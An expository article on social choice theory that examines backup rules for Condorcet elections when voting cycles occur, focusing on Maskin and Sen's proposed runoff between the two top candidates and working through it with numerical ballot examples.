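# What to Do When No Candidate Beats All the Others: Backup Rules for Condorcet Elections

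## Condorcet winners, cycles and the need for a backup rule

A Condorcet method elects one person from three or more candidates. Voters rank the candidates, and officials use the rankings to compare the candidates two at a time. A candidate who beats every rival in these comparisons wins. The method is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political philosopher, who proposed it in a 1785 book on probability and collective decisions. In the same book he showed that the method can fail to produce a winner, because sometimes every candidate loses to somebody. A Condorcet election therefore needs a backup rule, also called a completion rule, for that case, and voting theorists have proposed many of them.

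### Pairwise contests and the Condorcet winner

A ranking gives more information than a vote for one candidate. A voter who ranks X first, Y second and Z third would choose X over Y, X over Z and Y over Z in two-person races. For each pair of candidates, officials can count how many voters rank each above the other. This comparison is called a pairwise contest, and its margin is the winner's votes minus the loser's. A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats each of the others in a pairwise contest.

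Voters need not rank every candidate. In a 2017 article in The New York Review of Books, the economists Eric Maskin and Amartya Sen treat the candidates a voter leaves off as tied for last, so the ballot doesn't count for either one in a contest between two of them.

Condorcet came to pairwise contests by objecting to plurality rule, under which each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. Barnett translates the example in *The French Connection*. Sixty voters choose among candidates P, Q and R, and P wins under plurality rule with 23 votes to Q's 19 and R's 18. But the voters' full preferences show that R would beat P by 37 to 23 and Q by 41 to 19, and that Q would beat P by 35 to 25. Plurality rule thus elects the candidate who loses both pairwise contests and puts R, the Condorcet winner, last.

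### Why elect the Condorcet winner?

Condorcet justified his method as a way to find the truth. He treated each pairwise result as a proposition, such as "R is better than P", and looked for the set of propositions most likely to be correct. Modern supporters mostly appeal to the rights of majorities. Foley and Maskin (2025), in *Condorcet Voting*, imagine an election in which 45% of voters rank Red, Purple, Blue; 25% rank Purple, Red, Blue; and 30% rank Blue, Purple, Red. Red wins under plurality rule. Yet 55% of voters prefer Purple to Red and 70% prefer Purple to Blue, so electing Red overrides a majority that agrees on a specific alternative. Purple is also the compromise candidate, since Red's supporters prefer Purple to Blue and Blue's supporters prefer Purple to Red. And Red wins only because Blue is on the ballot. If Blue's supporters had put Purple first, Purple would have won outright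 with 55%, although nobody would have changed their mind about Red and Purple.

This last argument is about independence of irrelevant candidates, the principle that a candidate who has no chance should not decide which of the others wins. Plurality rule breaks this principle, and so does the Borda count, devised by Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, which gives a candidate one point on each ballot for every candidate ranked lower. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2008) gives an example with 100 voters, of whom 47 rank x, y, z, w; 49 rank y, z, x, w; and 4 rank w, x, y, z. Under the Borda count, y leads x by 245 to 198. If z, who is far from winning, drops out, x leads y by 147 to 145. In the pairwise contest, x beats y by 51 to 49 whether or not z runs. The paper also lists five conditions that a good rule should meet, including independence of irrelevant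 candidates, and proves that no rule meets all five for every possible set of ballots. This result is a close relative of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, the general reason why no voting rule is perfect. The paper also proves that pairwise majority rule meets the five conditions over a wider range of voters' preferences than essentially any other rule.

Some theorists reject the principle that a Condorcet winner should always win. The mathematician Donald Saari's argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* sets it out, uses an example of Condorcet's with 81 voters:

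| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30 | X, Y, Z |
| 1 | X, Z, Y |
| 29 | Y, X, Z |
| 10 | Y, Z, X |
| 10 | Z, X, Y |
| 1 | Z, Y, X |

X is the Condorcet winner, beating Y by 41 to 40 and Z by 60 to 21, but Y wins the Borda count by 109 to 101. Saari sets aside thirty voters, ten with each of the rankings XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Each candidate comes first, second and third equally often on these ballots, so Saari treats them as cancelling out. Three more ballots cancel in the same way. Of the 48 voters left, 28 rank Y first and X second, and 20 rank X first and Y second, so Y looks like the better choice.

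The disagreement is about whether the block of thirty carries any information. In that block X beats Y by 20 to 10, and X's one-vote majority in the whole electorate depends on it. Those votes should count if an election is a set of choices between two candidates, but the block is a perfect tie if the aim is to find an overall ordering. Steven Brams and Mathias Risse defend the Condorcet winner, Saari and Michael Dummett defend the Borda winner, and the dispute is unresolved. Condorcet methods also have a drawback, which Hervé Moulin proved in 1988. With four or more candidates, any method that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one will sometimes give a group of voters a result they like better if they don't vote.

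### How consistent voters produce a cycle

All of these arguments apply only when a Condorcet winner exists. The following 100 ballots, the standard example from here on, have none.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | A | B | C |
| 19 | B | C | A |
| 26 | C | B | A |
| 9 | C | A | B |

| Pairwise contest | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 55–45 | 10 |
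| B beats C | 65–35 | 30 |
| C beats A | 54–46 | 8 |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, a pattern called a cycle. Every voter has a consistent ranking. The cycle appears because a different group of voters makes up each majority. The 55 who prefer A to B are the 46 and the 9. The 65 who prefer B to C are the 46 and the 19. The 54 who prefer C to A are everyone except the 46. Nobody belongs to all three majorities, since that would mean preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

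A voter with a consistent ranking can belong to at most two of the three majorities in a cycle, so among 100 voters the majorities can add up to at most 200 votes. Each majority must exceed 50 votes, so a cycle needs a total of just over 150. The majorities above add up to 174. The total reaches the limit of two votes per voter in Dasgupta and Maskin's three-voter example, where the rankings are x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y, and each candidate loses to another by two votes to one.

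Condorcet's first example of a cycle has the same first-choice totals as the plurality example, 23, 19 and 18 out of 60, but different lower preferences. As Barnett reports it, A beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18 and C beats A by 35 to 25, the same cycle as in the 100 ballots. Condorcet called such results contradictory and took them as a sign that the voters' opinions were uncertain. His book gives instructions for choosing a winner in these cases by dropping the propositions with the weakest support, but he worked no example of them, and scholars still disagree about what they mean.

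The simplest argument for pairwise voting is that the majority should prevail, but in a cycle that principle alone cannot determine the winner, because whoever wins, a majority would prefer another candidate. If A takes office, 54 of the 100 voters would rather have C. If B does, 55 would rather have A, and if C does, 65 would rather have B.

### Three ways to describe the same ballots

Proposals for a backup rule draw on different facts about the ballots, and three terms cover most of what they need.

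The top cycle, also called the Smith set, is the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside the group. In the 100 ballots it contains A, B and C. No smaller group qualifies, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so any smaller group has a member who loses to someone outside it. If a fourth candidate D joined and all 100 voters ranked D last, the top cycle would still be A, B and C. *On the Cardinality of the Smith Set Under Impartial Culture* (2026) notes that when there is a Condorcet winner, the top cycle contains only that candidate. Leaving ties aside, the top cycle never has exactly two members, because one would beat the other and qualify alone. If it has three or more, they can always be arranged in a ring in which each beats the next.

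A candidate's aggregate support is the sum of their votes over all pairwise contests. The phrase comes from a newspaper article by Maskin and Sen (2016), *How Majority Rule Might Have Stopped Donald Trump*. In the 100 ballots, A has 55 votes against B and 46 against C, for a total of 101. B has 45 against A and 65 against C, for a total of 110. C has 54 against A and 35 against B, for a total of 89.

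When every voter ranks every candidate, these totals equal the Borda scores. A ballot that ranks A, B, C gives A a vote in two pairwise contests, B a vote in one and C none, and the Borda count awards the same 2, 1 and 0 points. A's Borda score is therefore 2 × 46 + 9 = 101, the same as its pairwise total. Barnett recounts that Borda proved the equivalence algebraically in 1784, using a scale of 3, 2 and 1, which adds one point per voter to every candidate's total and doesn't change the order. Borda preferred the points because holding a separate election for every pair would be awkward with many candidates. Condorcet used the same pairwise votes only to decide who won each contest, and made no further use of the totals.

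Instant runoff, also called ranked-choice voting, starts from first choices. A candidate whom more than half the voters rank first wins at once. Otherwise officials drop the candidate with the fewest first choices, move each of those ballots to the next remaining name on it, and repeat until someone has a majority. In the 100 ballots, A has 46 first choices, C has 35 and B has 19, so B drops out and B's 19 ballots move to C. Maine, Alaska and Australia use instant runoff on its own, and used that way it can fail to elect a Condorcet winner. In Foley and Maskin's example, Purple is the Condorcet winner but has the fewest first choices and is dropped in the first round, and Red then beats Blue.

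B has the fewest first choices but the most aggregate support, because 72 of the 100 voters rank B second.

### When a cycle cannot occur

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black found that cycles cannot occur when voters' preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when the candidates can be placed along one line, such as from left to right, and each voter has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from that favourite in either direction. Dasgupta and Maskin illustrate this with the American presidential election of 2000, placing Ralph Nader, Al Gore, George W. Bush and Pat Buchanan from left to right. A Gore voter might have ranked either Nader or Bush second, but was unlikely to rank Buchanan above Bush.

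In his proof, Black orders the voters by the position of their favourite candidate and lets M be the median voter's favourite. More than half the voters have a favourite who is M or someone to M's left. They all prefer M to every candidate on M's right, so M beats those candidates. More than half also have a favourite who is M or someone to M's right, so M beats every candidate on the left for the same reason. M is therefore a Condorcet winner.

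Cycles among the candidates other than the Condorcet winner are impossible too. Removing everyone outside a supposed cycle from the ballots leaves rankings that are still single-peaked, so one member of the cycle must beat all the others. This is a contradiction, because every member of a cycle loses to another member.

The 100 ballots narrowly violate Black's condition. When three candidates are on a line, no single-peaked voter ranks the middle one last. But 46 voters rank C last, 45 rank A last and 9 rank B last, so no candidate can be the middle one for all voters. B comes closest. If the nine voters who ranked C, A, B had ranked C, B, A instead, B would have beaten A by 54 to 46 and C by 65 to 35, making B the Condorcet winner.

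Some real voters also rank candidates in ways that don't fit a left-right order. For Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022, Foley and Maskin order the candidates from left to right as Mary Peltola, a Democrat, Nick Begich, a moderate Republican, and Sarah Palin, a more right-wing Republican. Palin supporters who ranked Peltola above Begich made up 2% of voters, and Peltola supporters who ranked Palin above Begich made up 2.5%. These voters were too few to produce a cycle, and Begich was the Condorcet winner. However, Alaska used instant runoff, and Peltola won the seat.

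Single-peakedness is sufficient to prevent cycles but not necessary. Dasgupta and Maskin show that cycles are also impossible among three candidates if no voter ranks a particular one of them second, which was nearly true of Jean-Marie Le Pen in France in 2002. Black's guarantee no longer holds when candidates differ on more than one dimension, such as economic policy and immigration. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) show in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that, under certain conditions on how opinions are spread, no alternative can gather a 64% majority against the position that the average voter likes best, though a bare majority can still overturn that position. If each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking, the probability that a single cycle includes every candidate approaches 1 as the number of candidates grows. Real electorates are much less random, and cycles in them are rare.

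### Where Condorcet methods part ways

Because cycles are rare, Foley and Maskin do not consider the choice of backup rule especially crucial, except for its effect on strategic voting, in which people misreport their rankings to get a better result. Election law must still specify a rule before voting begins, because choosing one after the count would amount to choosing the winner.

Theorists call a method Condorcet consistent if it elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes half a dozen such methods. According to *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025), Condorcet methods differ only in how they choose a winner when there is no Condorcet winner. If the nine voters who ranked C, A, B had put B second, every one of these methods would have elected B. On the actual ballots, the result depends on the backup rule.

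## Maskin and Sen's runoff between the two top candidates

Eric Maskin and Amartya Sen, Harvard professors and Nobel laureates in economics, suggested a runoff between the two top candidates when nobody beats every rival. They gave the idea one sentence in a 2016 newspaper article and one in a 2017 magazine essay. They explained who the top candidates are only in the 2016 article.

### What Maskin and Sen wrote

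Maskin and Sen's article appeared on the New York Times website on 28 April 2016 and in print on 1 May, while the Republican Party was still choosing its presidential candidate. They criticized plurality rule, noting that Donald Trump had won less than half the vote in each of the first 17 states he carried and arguing that several rivals might well have beaten him one on one. They proposed electing the Condorcet winner instead, but conceded that there might not be one. For example, Trump could defeat Ted Cruz, Cruz could defeat John Kasich, and Kasich could defeat Trump. They called this "quite unlikely in practice" but wanted a procedure ready for it. They wrote that one attractive possibility was a runoff between the two candidates with "the most aggregate support in the pairwise comparisons".

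Maskin and Sen gave no formula for aggregate support, although the natural reading is to sum each candidate's pairwise votes. They also did not say why they chose this measure, but an imaginary primary in the same article suggests a reason. In it, 40% of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Cruz; 35% rank Cruz, Kasich, Trump; and 25% rank Kasich, Cruz, Trump. Trump and Cruz have the most first choices, but Kasich has the most aggregate support, with 125 to Cruz's 95 and Trump's 80. Kasich is the Condorcet winner, so this election needs no backup rule, but the totals show how the measure favors a candidate whom most voters can accept.

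In *The Rules of the Game* (The New York Review of Books, 19 January 2017), Maskin and Sen extended the argument to presidential elections in general. They again said that elections rarely lack a Condorcet winner and again proposed a tie-breaking method, "such as having a runoff between the two top candidates". They didn't define "top". In ordinary runoff elections, the top two are the candidates with the most first choices, and a reader who had missed the 2016 article would probably assume the same here. On the 100 ballots, those two are A and C, and C would win the runoff 54 to 46, whereas the 2016 wording elects A. The 2017 phrase is most likely short for the 2016 wording, but nothing in the essay confirms this.

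*A Better Way to Choose Presidents* (Maskin and Sen 2017), a follow-up published on 8 June, answers readers' responses to the essay. It does not return to the backup rule, but one of its arguments bears on it. Some readers had proposed French-style runoff voting, where each voter names one candidate and the top two meet in a second round if nobody has a majority. Maskin and Sen objected that the first round can send the wrong candidates to the second. In 2017 Emmanuel Macron faced Marine Le Pen, although most evidence suggested that François Fillon, who came third, would easily have beaten Le Pen. In 2002 Jean-Marie Le Pen took second place from Lionel Jospin by 16.9% to 16.2% (Dasgupta and Maskin 2004, *The Fairest Vote of All*). Jacques Chirac then easily won the second round, but Maskin and Sen think Jospin might have beaten him. They accept the second round, which is a simple majority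 vote, and object only to how the finalists are chosen. Their own backup rule also depends on choosing finalists well.

### The 2016 version on the 100 ballots

B has 110 votes of aggregate support, A has 101 and C has 89, so A and B reach the final, which A wins by 55 to 45.

B leads A by nine votes when the rule picks the finalists but loses the final by ten, because 65 of B's 110 votes come from the contest with C, where A won only 46. Those votes put B in the final because aggregate support measures how a candidate does against the whole field, but they don't count in the runoff, which depends only on whether a majority prefers A or B.

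If aggregate support is a good enough measure to eliminate C, it is arguably good enough to elect B, as Black's method (covered in a later section) does. Maskin and Sen could reply that 55 voters prefer A to B, and that their whole case for Condorcet voting is that such a majority should prevail. But 54 voters prefer C to A, and the runoff never gives voters that choice.

With three candidates in a cycle, this problem is unavoidable. A final between A and B elects A, one between A and C elects C, and one between B and C elects B. In each case, the eliminated candidate would have beaten the winner. Choosing the finalists therefore decides the election. A good rule can still pick the elimination that is easiest to defend. The case for dropping C is that C has the least aggregate support and suffers the heaviest defeat, losing to B by 30 votes.

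### A second vote or a calculation from the same ballots

Maskin and Sen don't say whether voters would return to the polls for the runoff or officials would compute it from the rankings. Both readings are workable, but their wording weakly suggests a second vote. In the June 2017 essay, "runoff voting" means a real second round, as in France. In a 2021 discussion, Maskin called an elimination that officials compute from the rankings an "instant runoff", but the 2016 and 2017 proposals don't use the word "instant".

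If officials compute the runoff, it adds no new information, because the contest between A and B is one of the three they have already counted. The rule amounts to taking the two candidates with the most aggregate support and electing whichever beat the other. The result is available as soon as the count is finished, at no extra cost.

If the runoff is a second vote, the 55–45 result is only a forecast. A's 55 votes include 46 from A's own supporters and nine from C's, while B's 45 include 19 from B's own supporters and 26 from C's. C's 35 supporters no longer have a favourite in the race and might stay at home. If they all did, A would win by 46 to 19. If only the nine who prefer A stayed at home, A would still win by 46 to 45, so abstention among C's supporters cannot elect B on its own. But if 11 of A's own supporters stayed at home and everyone else voted, B would win by 45 to 44.

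Voters might also change their minds. Both finalists would campaign for C's supporters, and C might endorse one of them. Some voters who gave little thought to how they ranked their second and third choices would look more closely at the two remaining candidates. Only six voters would need to move from A to B for B to win 51 to 49. If opinions about C stayed the same, majorities would then prefer B to each rival, and the cycle would be gone. If A won again, the cycle would remain, and 54 voters would still prefer C to A.

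The best argument for a second vote is that the rankings may be a poor guide to what voters think of two people when those two are the only choice. A second vote also gives people less reason to complain that the winner was chosen by a calculation few of them understand. With only two names on the ballot, nobody gains by voting against their real preference, although people could still misreport their rankings in the first vote to influence who reaches the runoff.

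However, a second vote needs new ballots, polling places, staff and a second campaign, and nobody is elected to the office until it is over. France left two weeks between its rounds in 2017. Foley and Maskin note that Brazil, Russia and many other countries also hold runoffs, as do Georgia, Mississippi and Louisiana in general elections, so these places are already set up to hold them. A place that adopted Condorcet voting would have to keep a date and a budget ready for a runoff that might not be needed for decades. The 2016 proposal was for party primaries, where an unplanned extra vote would be especially awkward because states vote on a crowded calendar.

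### Six candidates and a one-step cut to two

When there are more than three candidates, the 2016 rule cuts the field to two by removing several people at once, and it can elect someone who loses to every member of the top cycle. In the following example, 100 voters rank six candidates. Each row gives a candidate's margin against each opponent, with a minus sign for a defeat.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Sum of margins |
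|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 12 | −6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| B | −12 | | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 6 | −10 | | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | −2 | −2 | −2 | | 2 | 40 | 36 |
| E | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | | 40 | 32 |
| F | −2 | −2 | −2 | −40 | −40 | | −86 |

A, B and C form the top cycle: A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and each of them beats D, E and F. When every voter ranks everyone, summed margins and aggregate support put the candidates in the same order. The total votes across the pairwise contests are 268 for D, 266 for E, 256 for A, 252 for B, 251 for C and 207 for F. D and E are therefore the finalists, and D wins the runoff by 51 to 49, even though A, B and C each beat D by the same margin.

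D and E reach the final only because F ran, since each of them beats F by 70 votes to 30. Without F, the summed margins would be 10 for A, 2 for B, 0 for C, −4 for D and −8 for E. A and B would be the finalists, and A would win by 56 to 44. F's candidacy therefore changes the winner from A to D, even though F loses to every other candidate. Maskin and Sen criticise plurality rule because minor candidates can change the result in this way.

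The rule fails here because it eliminates all but two candidates using a single set of totals. D's margin over F counts in full when the rule compares D with A, even though F is about to leave the race. Total vote runoff, which drops one candidate at a time and recalculates the totals after each removal, would drop F first and eventually elect A. Another remedy, discussed in the next section, is to admit only members of the top cycle to the final.

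Someone who trusts the Borda count could defend the result, because D has the highest Borda score of the six and D's three defeats are as narrow as possible with 100 complete ballots. But Maskin and Sen can't easily use this defence, because they argue that a majority's choice between two people should stand, and here three majorities choose someone else over D.

The example has six candidates because, leaving ties aside, the 2016 rule always elects someone from the top cycle when there are five or fewer. A candidate outside the top cycle loses to everyone in it, so an outsider can win the runoff only if both finalists are outsiders. When the summed margins of all the outsiders are added together, their contests with one another cancel, leaving only their defeats by the top cycle, so the total is negative. By the same reasoning, the top cycle's total is positive, so at least one of its members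 has a positive sum, and both finalists must have larger sums than that. Since the finalists' sums are positive, there must be a third outsider with a negative sum large enough to bring the outsiders' total below zero. A top cycle has at least three members, so the failure requires at least six candidates.

### How improbable is the pattern?

The obvious reply is that such an election will never happen. The backup rule applies only when there is no Condorcet winner, which is already rare, and this failure also requires at least six candidates and particular margins. For example, if A, B and C beat each of the others by 6 instead of 2, A would reach the final with D and win.

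The condition on the margins is less strange than it looks, though. Suppose A, B and C belong to a party with 51 voters, D, E and F belong to a party with 49, and every voter ranks all of their own party's candidates above all of the other's. Across the whole electorate, 47 voters rank the first party's candidates A, B, C; 36 rank them C, B, A; nine rank them C, A, B; and eight rank them B, C, A. Of the second party's three candidates, 70 voters rank F last and 30 rank F first, and 51 voters prefer D to E. These ballots produce every margin in the table. The larger party has three closely matched candidates, the smaller party has two good ones and an unpopular one, and under the 2016 rule the final is between two members of the smaller party.

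A polarised electorate could therefore easily produce the narrow margins. A cycle among A, B and C, together with a field of six, is unlikely. Foley and Maskin have proposed a primary that sends only three candidates to a Condorcet election, which would make the failure impossible. Large fields do occur elsewhere. In the 2021 discussion, Maskin mentioned 12 candidates in New York City's ranked election and said that the ballots of its Democratic mayoral primary contained no cycle. The reply that the failure would be rare is convincing, but it is a weak reason to write the one-step cut into law, since dropping candidates one at a time avoids the problem and needs only a little more arithmetic.

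### Maskin's other backup rules

Maskin proposed a different rule before the runoff, and he has since moved away from the runoff. In a footnote to their draft *Is Majority Rule the Best Voting Method?*, Dasgupta and Maskin (2003) proposed taking the candidates who win the most pairwise contests and electing the one among them with the highest Borda score. Their example is a cycle in which 35% of voters rank Gore, Bush, Nader; 33% rank Bush, Nader, Gore; and 32% rank Nader, Gore, Bush. Each candidate wins one contest, so the Borda scores decide, and Gore wins with 202 points to 201 for Bush and 197 for Nader. Dasgupta and Maskin give the same rule in *The Fairest Vote of All*, where they call it perhaps the simplest modification of majority rule. It handles the six-candidate election better than the runoff does, because A, B and C win four contests each and D wins only two, so D is out of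 contention and A wins.

On 30 August 2016, four months after the 2016 article, Maskin gave a different answer to the Canadian House of Commons Special Committee on Electoral Reform (*Evidence*, 2016). Asked what happens if nobody beats everyone, Maskin replied that "perhaps the simplest way" to break the tie was to apply first past the post (plurality rule), according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

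In the 2021 discussion printed with Maskin (2022), in *How to Improve Ranked-Choice Voting and Democracy*, the economist Richard Robb pointed out that New York would need a cycle-breaking rule before it could adopt majority rule, and asked what Maskin would propose. Maskin suggested another rule: compare the two candidates with the fewest first choices, eliminate the loser, and repeat until someone has a majority. A Condorcet winner always survives because they never lose a comparison. The process also produces a winner when there is a cycle, so it needs no separate backup rule.

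In a column that The Jordan Times printed as *How to depolarise American politics* (2024), Maskin and the law professor Edward Foley call it an attractive option to elect the candidate who loses by the smallest margin. They imagine a Senate race in Ohio in which Rob Portman beats J.D. Vance by 54 to 46, Vance beats Tim Ryan by 57 to 43, and Ryan beats Portman by 51 to 49. Portman would win under this rule because he loses by only 2 points. The 2016 runoff would also elect him, since he and Vance each have 103 votes of aggregate support to Ryan's 94, and he beats Vance in the final.

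By March 2025, in his primer with Foley, Maskin thought the choice of backup rule mattered little apart from its effect on strategic voting. The primer lists eight existing methods but not a runoff between two top candidates, although it cites the 2016 article. Foley and Maskin prefer a rule that resists strategic voting by eliminating the candidate with the lowest diversity score, which measures how many different rankings put that candidate first.

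*Multimember Districts?* (Maskin and Robinette, 2026), a New York Times article of 4 June, went further in the same direction by leaving the rule unnamed. Maskin wrote it with Robbie Robinette, his co-author on research into strategic voting. In the "highly improbable event" that no candidate beats all the others, they write, "a tiebreaking rule can determine the winner".

The specific rules give these results on the 100 ballots:

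| Date | Proposal | Backup rule | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Dasgupta and Maskin | Most pairwise wins, then highest Borda score | B |
| April 2016 | Maskin and Sen | Runoff between the two with the most aggregate support | A |
| August 2016 | Maskin's testimony on openparliament.ca | Most first choices | A |
| 2021 | Maskin | Repeated contests between the two with the fewest first choices | A |
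| 2024 | Column in The Jordan Times | Smallest margin of defeat | A |
| 2025 | Foley and Maskin | Repeatedly dropping the lowest diversity score | C |

Four of the six rules elect A, but every candidate wins under at least one of them. Foley and Maskin are therefore right about how often the backup rule will matter, but wrong that the choice isn't crucial when it does. *Eric Maskin (Economics Nobel co-Laureate 2007) gets into trouble on Arrow's theorem*, a page on a website that promotes range voting, in which voters score each candidate, argues that Maskin's majority rule is not a fully defined voting system until he says what happens when nobody beats everyone. The 2003 and 2016 proposals meet that objection, at least for rankings without ties. The 2017 phrase "the two top candidates" does not, because on these ballots it could mean a runoff that A wins or one that C wins.

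## Who counts as a top candidate when nobody beats everyone

In an election decided by pairwise contests, the Condorcet winner is usually considered the best candidate. Officials can often find a second-best the same way, by setting the winner aside and looking for a candidate who beats everyone left. Maskin and Sen's runoff between the top two candidates, however, applies only when there is no Condorcet winner. Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, object that defining those two "faces some of the same difficulties" as defining the best one.

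On the 100 ballots, A, B and C each win one pairwise contest and lose one, so their records are identical. Anyone who names two of them as the top candidates must rely on something other than who beat whom.

### Choosing the finalists chooses the winner

In the previous section's example with 100 ballots, each of the three possible finals had a different winner, who would have lost to the candidate left out. The same is true of any three-way cycle when the runoff uses the same ballots, because each candidate in the cycle beats one of the other two and loses to the other.

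With three candidates, a rule can elect any of them by dropping the one who beats that person and holding a runoff between the other two. For example, a backup rule that elects the candidate with the most first choices elects A, and a legislature could describe the same result as dropping C and holding a runoff. Any backup rule can therefore be described as a runoff, so describing it that way is no reason to adopt it.

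In larger fields the runoff does a little more. A candidate would win one possible final for each opponent they beat head-to-head. The six-candidate election in the previous section has 15 possible finals, of which A, B and C would each win four, D two, E one and F none. The 2016 rule happened to choose one of the two finals that D would win. Delemazure, Lang and colleagues (2022), in *Approval with Runoff*, consider a rule that allows any pair of finalists and note that it excludes only a candidate who loses to everyone, so a runoff by itself guarantees no more than that.

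### Three standards and three winners

Each pair of finalists on the 100 ballots matches a standard that somebody might reasonably use.

| Standard | A | B | C | Finalists | Winner | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate support | 101 | 110 | 89 | A and B | A, 55–45 | C, who beats A 54–46 |
| First choices | 46 | 19 | 35 | A and C | C, 54–46 | B, who beats C 65–35 |
| Approvals | 46 | 91 | 54 | B and C | B, 65–35 | A, who beats B 55–45 |

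Approval ballots let voters mark every candidate they find acceptable. A ranking doesn't show which candidates those are, so the last row is based on the assumption that the 46 voters who rank A first approve A and B, the next two groups (19 and 26 voters) approve B and C, and the last nine approve only C.

A small change in that assumption changes the winner. If the nine voters who rank C, A, B also approve A, A has 55 approvals to C's 54. The finalists are then A and B, and A wins instead of B. The nine prefer A to B, so they gain by approving a second candidate without changing their rankings.

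Points have the same weakness. Suppose a first choice is worth one point, a last choice nothing and a second choice some fraction *s*. The totals are 46 + 9*s* for A, 19 + 72*s* for B and 35 + 19*s* for C. A is always one of the top two. B overtakes C when *s* is above about 0.30, so the finalists are A and B, and A wins. When *s* is lower, the finalists are A and C, and C wins. Aggregate support is equivalent to setting *s* at 0.5 and counting first choices to setting it at 0, but the ballots don't show how much a second choice is worth.

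### Picking two finalists from approval ballots

Even when everyone agrees to use approvals, "the top two" can be defined in several ways. The obvious choice is the two candidates with the most approvals, and Remzi Sanver considered a runoff between them in 2010. Delemazure, Sanver and their co-authors treat that runoff as one member of a family of rules, because a good pair of finalists might be the two most popular candidates or two who represent different parts of the electorate.

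The difference matters when candidates resemble each other. In their example, with names added, two voters approve both Gold and Green and prefer Gold, while a third approves only Green. Gold beats Green by 2 to 1. Then Lime enters the race, and the voters treat Lime almost exactly as they treat Green. Green and Lime have three approvals each and Gold has two, so Green and Lime reach the final and Gold is eliminated, despite beating each of them by 2 to 1.

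A rule can prevent this by choosing the pair for which the most voters approve exactly one of the two. Two near-copies then score zero, because everyone who approves one also approves the other. On the 100 ballots, with the approvals in the table, A and C score 100, B and C score 55, and A and B score 45, so A and C are the finalists and C wins. If "top two" instead means the most-approved pair, the finalists are B and C, and B wins on the same ballots.

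Delemazure and colleagues prove that no approval runoff that is fully immune to near-copies can also guarantee that a candidate loses whenever every voter ranks a better-approved rival higher. They also prove that no rule that treats all voters equally and all candidates equally can combine even a weaker form of that immunity with the guarantee that extra support never hurts a candidate. Choosing the two most approved candidates keeps both guarantees, but it lets a party fill the final with two similar people.

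Green-Armytage and Tideman (2020) compared nine ways to choose finalists, using real data and simulations. The ordinary runoff between the two candidates with the most first choices did particularly badly. Choosing finalists by approvals did slightly better overall, but worse on how well the finalists represented the voters and on resistance to strategic voting.

Approvals can also settle a cycle without a runoff. *Choosing by means of approval-preferential voting. The path-revised approval choice* (2014) describes a method by Steven Brams and Sanver for elections in which two or more candidates have majority approval. The method elects the Condorcet winner among them or, if there is none, the most approved member of their top cycle. On the 100 ballots, only B and C have majority approval, and B beats C. If the last nine voters also approve A, all three have majority approval and the cycle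 returns, but B wins again because it has the most approvals, 91. By contrast, the runoff between the two most approved candidates elects B in one case and A in the other.

### Why wins and losses cannot name two

All these standards add something to the pairwise results, and they disagree because they add different things. A method that uses only the list of who beats whom can't narrow the field at all in a three-way cycle, though a purist might prefer such a method because the Condorcet standard itself needs only that list.

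If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, any method that depends only on who beats whom and treats all candidates alike must return all three. If we rename A as B, B as C and C as A, the same three wins remain, so the method must return the same set. Because it treats candidates alike, that set must also be the original one with the names changed. So if A is in the set, B must be too, and by the same reasoning, if any one candidate is in the set, the other two are as well.

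Picking two finalists fails the same test, because renaming the candidates turns A and B into B and C. So a rule that picks exactly two must either use more information than who beats whom or treat the candidates unequally, for example by favouring an incumbent. Felix Brandt, Markus Brill and Paul Harrenstein give the general result in a chapter on tournaments in the *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* (Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues, 2016).

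Occasionally the full rankings don't help either. In Dasgupta and Maskin's example, three voters rank the candidates x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. Renaming x as y, y as z and z as x produces the same three ballots, so no method that treats all voters equally and all candidates equally can pick two finalists without a lottery. The 100 ballots don't have this symmetry, because the margins are 10, 30 and 8.

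### Choice sets with four or more candidates

With four or more candidates, head-to-head wins and losses can rule some of them out. The tournament chapter describes about a dozen methods that return a set of candidates, and three of them are natural ways to define who is still in contention. These three give different results for a four-candidate pattern in the chapter, which arises if a third of the voters rank W, X, Y, Z, a third rank X, Y, Z, W, and a third rank Z, W, X, Y.

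| Candidate | Beats | Loses to | In the top cycle? | In the uncovered set? | Most pairwise wins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | X, Y | Z | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| X | Y, Z | W | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Y | Z | W, X | Yes | No | No |
| Z | W | X, Y | Yes | Yes | No |

The top cycle contains every candidate, because W beats X, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats W. It is the most inclusive of the three sets, and here it is too inclusive, because it contains Y even though every voter ranks X above Y.

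The uncovered set is stricter. One candidate covers another by beating them and everyone they beat. X covers Y because X beats both Y and Z, the only candidate Y beats. The uncovered set contains everyone whom nobody covers. These are the candidates who can reach each rival in at most two steps, either by beating the rival or by beating someone who beats the rival. Z loses to X but beats W, who beats X, so Z stays. Y is excluded because it needs three steps to reach X, through Z and W. According to Brandt and colleagues, among methods that use only wins and losses, the uncovered set is the largest that never includes a candidate whom every voter ranks below the same rival.

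W and X have the most pairwise wins, with two each. Every candidate with the most wins is in the uncovered set, because a candidate who covers another always has at least one more win. Every candidate in the uncovered set is also in the top cycle, because members of the top cycle cover all outsiders.

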